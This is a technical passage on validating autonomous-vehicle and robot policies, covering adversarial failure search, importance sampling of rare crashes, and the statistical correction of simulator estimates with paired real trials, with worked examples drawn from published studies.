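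Repeated failures badly inflated the count in DreamTest's DonkeyCar experiments. With the genetic algorithm, an average of 36.8 of the 50 confirmed runs failed, but 33.0 of those were exact repeats of failures in the training log, from which the search had started. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate surrogate kept the search close to known failures, while less accurate ones let it move further away and find others. Ranking new configurations avoided the repeats and found an average of 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 for the genetic algorithm.

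Another remedy is to reward the adversary for finding varied failures. Corso, Du and colleagues give it a bonus for each failure, based on the average distance between that failure's trajectory and those of the failures already found. Without the bonus, their search of a scene with two cars and two pedestrians mostly found one kind of failure, in which the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked too close to the car. If the bonus is too large, the adversary can favor unusual failures over likely ones.

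Testers can also group the failures afterwards and count the groups. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them by features such as speed, braking and distance. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the computationally demanding simulator alone. But SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly across the groups, scoring 43% on a measure of evenness, compared with 80% for that simulator, so many of its 247 failures per campaign were probably variants of a few types.

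A search that covers every group may still miss some of the ways the system can fail, because the groups contain only failures that some method found. The groups also don't correspond one-to-one with faults, since crashes that look alike can have different causes and a single fault can cause crashes that look different. The most direct check is to repair a fault, rerun all the failures to see which ones remain, and then search again.

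### Failures that only the simulator produces

A search for the lowest robustness value also finds cases where the simulator makes a run look worse than it would be in reality. If the simulated camera loses the pedestrian at a certain low sun angle where a real camera would not, the search will soon concentrate on low sun. The search that Borg and colleagues ran in PreScan probably had this problem.

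Rerunning each failure in a more detailed simulator removes some of these spurious failures, but it confirms only that the remaining ones also occur in that simulator. SimFusion's confirmed failures may still come from errors in CARLA or BeamNG. An independently built simulator is a better check, and a paired trial is better still for the most important failures. Adaptive stress testing favours likely disturbances, which helps rule out absurd pedestrian behaviour but doesn't correct a wrong friction coefficient.

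### Counting failures, or finding none

As with covering arrays, the share of runs that fail in a search is not an estimate of how often the policy would fail on the road. In SimFusion's pedestrian experiments, confirmed failures made up 2% of the tests with only the simulator that needs less compute, 20% with the one that needs more, and 60% with SimFusion, although the driving system and the range of scenarios were the same.

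The most likely failure gives only limited information about how often the system fails. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that its probability is an upper limit for each other failure, but the total can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total is about one in 200. The limit also holds only if the search found the true maximum, and they warn that it may find only a local one. Methods such as the one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimate the total probability of failure and find individual failures in the process.

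A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exist. In the cut-in scenario, 3,675 tests over six campaigns in the fast simulator produced no confirmed failures, while 40% of the tests in the slow simulator failed. The outcome also varies with the random starting point. With the slow simulator alone, the six pedestrian campaigns found between 32 and 150 failures each.

A tester who finds no failures should report the simulator, the parameter ranges, the number of runs and the number of independent searches. The tester can also check the search itself by planting a fault, such as a 0.3 s delay in the policy's braking in some conditions, and seeing whether the search finds it within the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find anything in the original policy means very little. Finding the fault is evidence that the search can find others of that kind,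 though perhaps not other kinds.

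## Estimating how often rare failures occur

In the pedestrian example, the crude policy fails at walking speeds from about 0.6 to 1.3 m/s. How often it would fail on the road depends on how fast people cross. If their speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, it fails in about a third of encounters. If most of the people crossing are runners, and speeds have a mean of 2.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s, the same policy fails in less than 0.2% of encounters.

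Estimating a failure rate requires a scenario distribution, which gives the probability of each scenario in the traffic the policy will encounter. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for safety tests, warns that predefined scenarios give unreliable crash rates because they don't occur in their natural proportions.

### Where the distribution comes from

Testers usually estimate the distribution from recorded traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,701 cut-ins extracted from a public driving dataset. Each cut-in provides a distance and a relative speed from when the other car began to change lanes.

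Such a short list of parameters can't describe a whole drive, because the distribution also has to cover every later move of the other road users. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a traffic model that assigns a probability to each manoeuvre of each surrounding vehicle at every step. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the manoeuvres that follow.

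Aviation engineers fit encounter models to radar tracks of aircraft. Software draws pairs of converging flight paths from a model and simulates each encounter. Multiplying the share of encounters that end in a collision by the number of encounters per flight hour gives the collision rate per flight hour. The same conversion works for a driving policy's encounters with pedestrians. A policy that fails in one of 10,000 crossings and meets a crossing pedestrian every 2 km fails about once every 20,000 km.

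Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show how often human errors cause them. Liu and colleagues therefore add errors to their simulated drivers. At each step, a driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The software compares the resulting crashes with real crash statistics and scales the probability of each kind of error up or down, by at most a factor of two. It then reruns the simulation and repeats the adjustment, because crash rates are only roughly proportional to error rates.

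After this calibration, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The calibration was designed to produce this match, which makes it weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. The match also covers only human drivers among other human drivers. Different mixtures of human error could produce the same crash statistics but endanger an automated car to different degrees, for example if the car brakes more abruptly than people do.

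### How many random runs a claim needs

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random from the distribution, run them and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $\mu$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all pass is $(1-\mu)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\mu)} \approx \frac{3}{\mu}.$$

If $n$ runs produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the same claim takes about 4.7 million runs.

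Measuring the rate takes far more runs. In $n$ runs with failure rate $\mu$, the expected number of failures is $n\mu$, and the observed number typically differs from it by about $\sqrt{n\mu}$, so the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which at a rate of one in a million takes about 100 million runs. At 10 seconds per run, that would occupy 1,000 processors for about 12 days. A 95% confidence interval of ±10% would take about 384 million runs.

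*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the classic statement of this problem, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive on real roads to demonstrate their safety. The table gives the miles needed to support each of three claims with 95% confidence. The column headings give the rates for human drivers in the United States per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
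|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if the test has no failure | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the first figure and about 400 and 500 years for the two below it. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to drive the same number of miles. Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because the calculations assume the human rates are known, although many crashes go unreported and the death rate changes over time.

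*Driving to Safety* considers only a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and considers how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose a car either never causes a death or causes deaths at ten times the human rate, and it drives 10 million miles without one. Engineers who were 90% confident that the car never causes a death can now be about 96% confident, while those who were 50% confident can be only about 75% confident. The post agrees that strong claims are hard to prove.

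### Importance sampling

In a simulator, the tester can choose how often each situation occurs. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality, then corrects for this when counting failures.

Write $x$ for everything that chance decides in a run, such as the pedestrian's walking speed or the manoeuvres of other cars. Let $p(x)$ be its probability in real traffic, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is the sum of $p(x)F(x)$ over all possible $x$. Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability $q(x)$ of drawing $x$ in the test doesn't change the sum:

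$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, in which each failure counts as $W(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. The tester therefore draws $n$ scenarios from $q$ and calculates

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\,F(x_i).$$

On average, this estimate equals $\mu$ exactly, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every scenario that can occur and fail.

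Suppose fog occurs in one of 1,000 encounters, and the policy fails in 1% of foggy encounters and never otherwise. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who puts fog in half of 10,000 runs sees about 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is one in 100,000. Its relative error is about 14%, and plain random testing would need about 5 million runs for the same precision.

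The reduction in runs depends on how often the sampled runs fail and how much the failures' weights vary. If a share $f$ of the $n$ runs fail and all the failures have the same weight, the relative error is $\sqrt{(1-f)/(nf)}$. With $f$ = 10%, a relative error of 10% takes 900 runs, of which about 90 fail. If the true failure rate is one in a million, each failure has a weight of 0.00001, and plain testing would need 100 million runs to reach the same error.

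In theory, a single run could be enough to estimate the failure rate $\mu$. If the sampler drew only failing scenarios, in proportion to their natural probabilities, every weight would equal $\mu$. But building that sampler would require already knowing $\mu$.

### When a few weights dominate

An estimate can be badly wrong if the sampler rarely produces one type of failure. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, with half the failures caused by cut-ins and half by pedestrians stepping out from behind a van. The sampler concentrates on cut-ins, and 10% of its runs end in a cut-in failure, each with a weight of 0.000005. Only one run in 10,000 ends in a pedestrian failure, so each of these has a weight of 0.005, a thousand times as much.

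In 900 runs, there is a 91% chance that no pedestrian failure appears. In that case, the estimate is about half the true rate, but its calculated error is still about 10%. If one pedestrian failure appears, the estimate is about six times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but a single test of this size almost always gives a wrong estimate. Reducing the actual error to 10% would take about 250,000 runs.

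A large weight is easy to detect once it has appeared. Testers can calculate the effective number of failures,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum W\right)^2}{\sum W^2},$$

where both sums run over the failed runs. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of failures. With 90 cut-in failures and one pedestrian failure, it is about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one run. A plot of the estimate after each run would show a sudden jump.

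If no pedestrian failure has appeared, however, the effective number is 90, which gives no sign of a problem. The tester then needs other evidence, such as a second sampler built differently or a separate search for new kinds of failure. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes samplers that first find dominating points, the most likely scenarios in the different dangerous regions, and then draw scenarios around all of them. These samplers work only if the search finds every region that matters.

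Unequal weights are a particular problem in long runs, because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If each of 100 steps multiplies the weight by either 0.9 or 1.1, the final weight can range from about 0.00003 to about 14,000.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) limits this problem by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at selected moments.

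1. **Start with natural traffic.** Every 0.1 s, a model fitted to recorded driving gives each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 accelerations and two lane changes.
2. **Look for danger.** The software estimates which vehicle could cause a crash within about a second, and by which manoeuvre. At most moments there is no such vehicle, and all the traffic behaves naturally.
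3. **Change one probability.** If there is one, a neural network sets the probability of its dangerous manoeuvre to a value between 0.1% and 99.9%. The other vehicles still behave naturally.
4. **Update the weight.** Suppose the network raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.1% to 10%. If the vehicle cuts in, the software multiplies the run's weight by 0.01. If it doesn't, the software multiplies the weight by 0.999/0.9, or 1.11.
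5. **Record the result.** A crash counts as the run's final weight.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which penalises crashes that have large weights. The reward is zero for runs without a crash, so most of the data carries almost no information. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps at which no manoeuvre could affect the chance of a crash and joins the rest. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the steps.

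At first, the training could also produce a sampler that missed some crashes, which made the test underestimate the crash rate. When the network collected its own training data, the data contained no crashes caused by manoeuvres it hadn't selected, and the network could reduce its penalty by avoiding crashes with large weights. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the data with a fixed 1% probability of the dangerous manoeuvre.

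The table compares the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of ±30%.

| Test | Plain random testing | Learned sampler | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
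| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first test, 0.32% of the sampled runs ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the natural rate. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so the unequal weights increased the number of runs needed about tenfold.

Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of this test and got a crash rate that matched the learned sampler's. At the rate they report, those simulations contained only about 37 crashes, so the rate from plain simulation is uncertain by roughly ±27%. The agreement rules out a large error in the learned sampler but not an error of 20%. The comparisons for individual types of crash depend on even fewer crashes.

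The factors for the real car are less informative than the simulated ones. The car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual traffic, but Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model to keep the number of laps manageable. The results therefore can't be used as estimates of the car's crash rate in real traffic. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the test covered planning and control but not perception. None of the factors includes the computation for training the network, which used 500 processor cores.

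### What later studies changed

The sampler relies on a prediction of how the tested car will respond, because it chooses a dangerous manoeuvre before the car reacts. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested what happens when that prediction is wrong. They estimated the crash rate of simulated cars while overtaking, using a method without a learned network that Feng's group had published in 2021. When the prediction was based on a more cautious car than the one under test, the estimate didn't converge to the true crash rate, because the sampler rarely chose manoeuvres that would make the tested car crash but not the more cautious one.

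Combining three assumed driving styles corrected the estimates for all three cars tested. The combination needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs than plain testing, or 43 to 46 times fewer when adjusted to each car. These reductions are far smaller than the roughly 2,000-fold one in the *Nature* study, although the scenarios and methods differ. Yang and colleagues didn't test the 2023 sampler, which also gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated car without retraining. Given their result, a tester should still check the sampler against plain simulation for more than one kind of car.

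In 2026, Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in their calibrated traffic on a simulated copy of a test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports about 3,500 test runs that took around 936 hours.

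Such a high crash rate makes this a fairly easy test of the sampling method. About 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would contain 30 crashes, enough for the precision that Feng and colleagues used. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same number of crashes would take 10 million miles, so importance sampling would save much more simulated driving.

### Errors outside the confidence interval

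The confidence interval covers only the error from running a limited number of scenarios. It assumes that the scenario distribution is right and that the simulated failures would also occur in reality.

Suppose the tester in the fog example assumes that fog is present in one in 1,000 encounters, but the true figure is one in 500. The true failure rate is then two in 100,000, but the test still gives an estimate of about one in 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000. A million more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. An error in the environment model has the same effect. If the real car fails in 3% of foggy encounters and the simulated one in 1%, the estimate is too low by a factor of three.

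The distribution is often least certain where importance sampling draws most of its scenarios. If a certain kind of very close cut-in never appears among 11,701 recorded ones, the $3/n$ rule gives only an upper limit on its frequency, about one in 3,900 cut-ins. A curve fitted to the recordings might give a frequency of one in a million. If the policy crashes every time this cut-in happens, the estimated crash rate could be too low by a factor of more than 200, and the simulation would not reveal the error. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biased distributions among the limitations of existing simulations of dangerous traffic.

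Testers can check how much the estimate depends on the assumed distribution without running new simulations, by recalculating the weights with a different $p(x)$. In the fog example, doubling the assumed share of fog doubles the weight of every failure from 0.002 to 0.004, and the estimate rises to two in 100,000. Reporting estimates for several plausible distributions shows the uncertainty about $p(x)$, which the confidence interval does not include.

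Reweighting the simulated runs can't correct an error in the environment model, because the error changes which runs fail. The tester needs real trials to find out how large the error is.

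## Correcting simulated results with real trials

A tester can run many scenarios in simulation, repeat a random few in reality, measure the simulator's average error on those few, and subtract that error from the simulated result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combined a few reliable measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. In closed-loop testing, the simulator supplies the predictions.

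### One estimate, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a braking policy would pass in real encounters with pedestrians. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Draw the scenarios.** The tester draws 1,020 encounters at random from the scenario distribution.
2. **Run the pairs.** The tester picks 20 of them at random and runs each one both in simulation and on a test track with a dummy.
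3. **Simulate the rest.** The policy passes 720 of the other 1,000 encounters, or 72%.
4. **Measure the error.** The 20 pairs give these results:

| | Simulated pass | Simulated fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real pass | 12 | 1 |
| Real fail | 3 | 4 |

The policy passes 15 of the 20 in simulation (75%) and 13 in reality (65%), so the simulator is 10 points too generous.

5. **Subtract it.** The corrected pass rate is 72% − 10% = 62%.

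Write $y_i$ for the real score in pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the simulated score in the same pair, and $\hat{y}'_j$ for the scores of the $N$ scenarios that the tester only simulated. With $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \hat{y}_i\right).$$

The second term is the rectifier, −0.10 in this example.

We can also read the same calculation as a correction to the real trials. In simulation, the policy passed 75% of the 20 paired encounters and 72% of the others, so the 20 were probably slightly easier than average. The method therefore lowers the real pass rate by 3 points, from 65% to 62%.

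### Valid with any simulator, useful only with a good one

The tester chose the pairs at random, so the simulated scores have the same expected value in both groups. The simulated scores therefore cancel on average, leaving the real pass rate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that this holds for any source of predictions, however poor. If the simulator passed every scenario, its pass rate would be 100% in both groups, and the estimate would be the 65% from the real trials.

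A poor simulator can still make the estimate less precise. The 20 real trials alone have a standard error of 10.7 points, and the correction reduces it to 9.8. If the simulator's verdicts were coin tosses, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its variance would be more than double that of the real trials alone. The tester would then need about 42 real trials to match the precision of 20 without simulation.

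According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), this form of the method helps only when the differences $y_i - \hat{y}_i$ vary less than the real scores do. In the example, the differences have a variance of 0.19 and the real scores have a variance of 0.23, so simulation helps a little.

### Control variates

A tester can get more from a mediocre simulator by giving it less weight. This is the method of control variates, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply to robots and automated cars. It multiplies every simulated score by a number $\beta$:

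$$\hat{\mu}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \beta\hat{y}_i\right) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\beta\hat{y}'_j.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the estimate above, and setting $\beta = 0$ uses only the real trials. The best $\beta$ is the covariance of the real and simulated scores divided by the variance of the simulated scores, times $N/(N+n)$. In the example, $\beta$ is about 0.6, the estimate is 63%, and the standard error falls to 9.0 points.

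If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real scores and $\rho$ the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same scenario, the variance of the best estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With unlimited simulation, the bracket shrinks to its minimum, $1-\rho^2$. The table shows how many paired trials are then needed to match 100 real trials without simulation. The middle column assumes that the real and simulated scores have equal variance.

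| Correlation $\rho$ | Pairs needed, $\beta = 1$ | Pairs needed, best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the real trials, while 0.9 saves about four fifths.

In practice, the tester has to estimate $\beta$ from the same few pairs, which adds error. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed scores, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the method to beat real trials alone. With 20 pairs, the threshold is 0.24. They also find that using the same pairs to choose $\beta$ and calculate the confidence interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the pairs in half avoids this but raises the threshold to 0.35.

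The tester won't know the correlation precisely either. In the example it is 0.54, but with 20 pairs a rough 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.80. The saving could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60%. Comparing two simulators by their correlations takes several hundred pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

Luo and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget. If a real trial costs $c$ times as much as a simulated run, the best number of simulated runs per real trial, counting the paired ones, is

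$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\,\sqrt{c}.$$

With $c = 100$, the best number of simulations per real trial is about 10 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 21 for 0.9. Running thousands per real trial makes sense only if simulations cost almost nothing or the correlation is extremely high.

### Across scenarios, for one policy

These formulas use the correlation between a single policy's simulated and real results across scenarios, which determines how many real trials simulation can save. Most published simulator checks instead report a correlation across policies. Jeon and colleagues, for example, found a high correlation across eight policies, which shows that their world model ranks policies well but not whether any one policy fails in the same scenarios in the model as on the real robot.

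Suppose three policies pass 90%, 60% and 30% of scenarios both in reality and in simulation, but the simulated failures fall at random among the scenarios. Simulated and real pass rates have a correlation of 1 across policies, but each policy's simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of 0 across scenarios, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. The simulated pass rates are exactly right, but the tester can't know that without running enough real trials to measure the real pass rates.

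A badly biased simulator can still greatly reduce the number of real trials needed. If it adds 0.5 m to the clearance in every scenario, the correlation between simulated and real clearance across scenarios is 1, and pairing real trials with simulated ones removes the error completely from the estimated average clearance.

### SureSim: robot arms

Badithela and colleagues tested the method, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the simulated runs without a real counterpart, they took more than 2,100 other objects from an existing library. They scored each run between 0 and 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

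They tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. The table gives averages over 100 random selections of 60 pairs. For the diffusion policy, each real score is the average of five runs with the same object.

| Test | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
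|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the third test, the real robot almost always succeeded, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. The occasional simulated failures were unrelated to the real ones and only added noise. A simulator that is useful for a policy in one set of conditions can therefore be useless for the same policy in easier conditions.

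The savings in the first two tests are smaller than the roughly 50% and 35% that the correlations would allow, based on $1-\rho^2$. This is probably mainly because SureSim's confidence intervals hold for any number of trials and any scores between 0 and 1, which makes them wider. More simulation wouldn't have helped much. For π0, the intervals stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulated runs, because the differences within the 60 pairs limited how narrow they could get.

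Chance in the trials also lowers the correlation. Badithela and colleagues note that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of the scenarios and 50% of the time in the rest. Even if the simulator were perfect, results from one simulated run per scenario would have a correlation of only 0.19 with results from one real trial per scenario, which would reduce the number of real trials needed by less than 4%. Averaging many simulated runs of each scenario would raise the correlation to 0.44 and the reduction to 19%. Badithela and colleagues used a similar method, averaging 20 simulated runs from positions close to the starting position of each real trial.

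### Sim2Val: recorded drives

Luo and colleagues report much larger savings for an automated car. They rebuilt events from real test drives in a neural reconstruction simulator, using the same driving policy in the real and simulated drives. Each simulation replayed the first 2 seconds of the recording, then the policy drove for 8 seconds. They measured the car's distance from the nearest other vehicle and from the lane centre.

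The study used 138 pairs of real and simulated events at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, plus 781 and 423 simulated events, respectively, without a real counterpart. Compared with using the real drives alone, this reduced the variance of the estimates by 69.5% to 82.9%. The reduction was largest for the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, where the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.995. For that measure, the 138 pairs gave the same precision as 807 real samples without simulation.

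At such a high correlation, the number of simulated events limits the reduction. The variance formula gives a reduction of about 84% with 781 extra simulations, close to what Luo and colleagues found, and 99% with unlimited simulations.

They also used nuPlan simulations with non-reactive traffic, which take less compute, to reduce the number of runs needed with reactive traffic. In scenes near a long vehicle, the two kinds of simulation had a correlation of 0.79 for distance from the human driver's path, and 350 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 715 runs with reactive traffic. The "real" test in a pair can thus be any test that the tester trusts more than the other one, although the result is then only as reliable as that test.

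### Why the savings differ

Most of the difference between SureSim and Sim2Val comes from what they measured. Sim2Val measured the distance to the nearest vehicle, which depends heavily on the scene, because a car on an empty road is far from other vehicles in both the recording and the simulation. Its simulations also began with the same 2 seconds of driving as the real events, which left only 8 seconds for the two to diverge. SureSim measured whether a gripper holds an unfamiliar object. That depends on friction and on differences of millimetres in position, and a model made from one photograph may get both wrong.

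A high correlation for average distance doesn't mean the simulator predicts collisions equally well. The variance Luo and colleagues report for distance at intersections corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 m between events, if their unit is metres. Even with a correlation of 0.995, a prediction from the simulated distance would typically be wrong by about 1.2 m. That error hardly affects an average of 10 m, but it is larger than the 1 m clearance the oracle requires in the pedestrian example.

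Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that the method alone doesn't guarantee large savings. They measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands over 2 seconds. The correlation between 200 real trials and their simulated counterparts was only 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by 0.3%.

Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the result without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. When those are counted, the variance fell by only about 6%. Some of this gain may also come from the command, which the network could use without a simulator.

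### Checking a correction against 300 real trials

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, tested the correction against a larger set of real trials. A robot had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, they ran three sets of 20 pairs, 1,000 further simulations and 300 separate real trials as a reference. They used the simple form with $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | Real trials only (three sets of 20) | Corrected estimates | Reference |
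|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates agree with one another much better than the uncorrected ones, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the method makes small real tests more stable. But the close agreement is probably luck, which is quite possible with only three estimates per policy. By Badithela and colleagues' rule, the correction should make the estimates for both policies less precise, because the differences between paired simulated and real results vary more than the real results do. For π0.5, the two results differed in 19 of 60 pairs, so the differences have a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results. For π0, the variances are 0.25 and 0.24. With the best $\beta$, the same pairs would reduce the number of real trials needed by about 10% for π0.5 and 23% for π0.

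Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that correction methods depend on the simulator's fidelity and that abundant simulation doesn't bring proportional gains. They instead use simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and give that result more weight when the prediction is more confident. The method needs no matched pairs, but the weights can bias the estimate, so it beats a plain average only if it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias.

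### Drawing the real trials from the right conditions

The correction is valid only if the paired simulated and real trials are a random sample of the conditions the estimate covers. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of simulated encounters on both dry and wet roads, but in reality fails in 5% of encounters on dry roads and 40% on wet ones. If a fifth of encounters happen on wet roads, the true failure rate is 12%. A tester who runs the real trials only on dry roads will measure no bias and report 5%.

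Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real testing often concentrates on interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks this assumption. Testers can still choose scenarios deliberately if they know the probability of choosing each one and reweight the pairs, as in importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues suggest running more real trials where simulation and reality are likely to differ. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose up to 100 real robot trials by camera viewpoint, table height and object position instead of at random.

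The simulation-only scenarios must also come from the same conditions, and SureSim meets this requirement only approximately. In the π0 test with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the real objects and 0.77 for the library objects. The correction therefore moves the estimate from the measured 0.83 to about 0.78. Chance may explain some of the gap, but the library probably contains harder objects. The right figure depends on which objects the tester wants the result to cover.

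### Keeping the policy and the simulator fixed

The measured bias applies to one policy in one version of the simulator, so a retrained policy needs new real trials. Luo and colleagues suggest using the earlier policy's real results to choose $\beta$, or substituting them for the simulated scores if the new policy has real trials in some of the same scenarios.

The tester needs paired trials for the correction that were not used to tune the simulator. If the tester picks the best of many policies by simulated score, they should run the real trials for the correction after making that choice.

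### Failures that the real trials miss

Suppose the real car fails in one of 1,000 encounters because low sun blinds its camera, and the simulator doesn't reproduce this. There is a 94% chance that none of 60 paired trials includes such a failure. If none does, the rectifier doesn't account for these failures, and the corrected failure rate is too low by one in 1,000. Ruling out missed failures at that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 real trials without one.

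The calculated uncertainty may not reveal this problem. If all 60 pairs agree, their differences have an estimated variance of zero, so an interval based on that variance looks very narrow. Badithela and colleagues criticise Sim2Val's intervals because a variance estimated from few pairs can be too low. In their experiments, adding simulations could reduce the share of these intervals that contained the true value. SureSim's intervals avoid this but are wide. For the diffusion policy, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too wide to support a claim about rare failures.

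*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure types that testing hasn't yet revealed. The bound shows how much risk may remain, but testers can't use it to correct the simulator for that risk. They can run more real trials in conditions where failures seem likely and weight the results appropriately. This adds more failures to the pairs, though mostly of the kinds that testers already expect.
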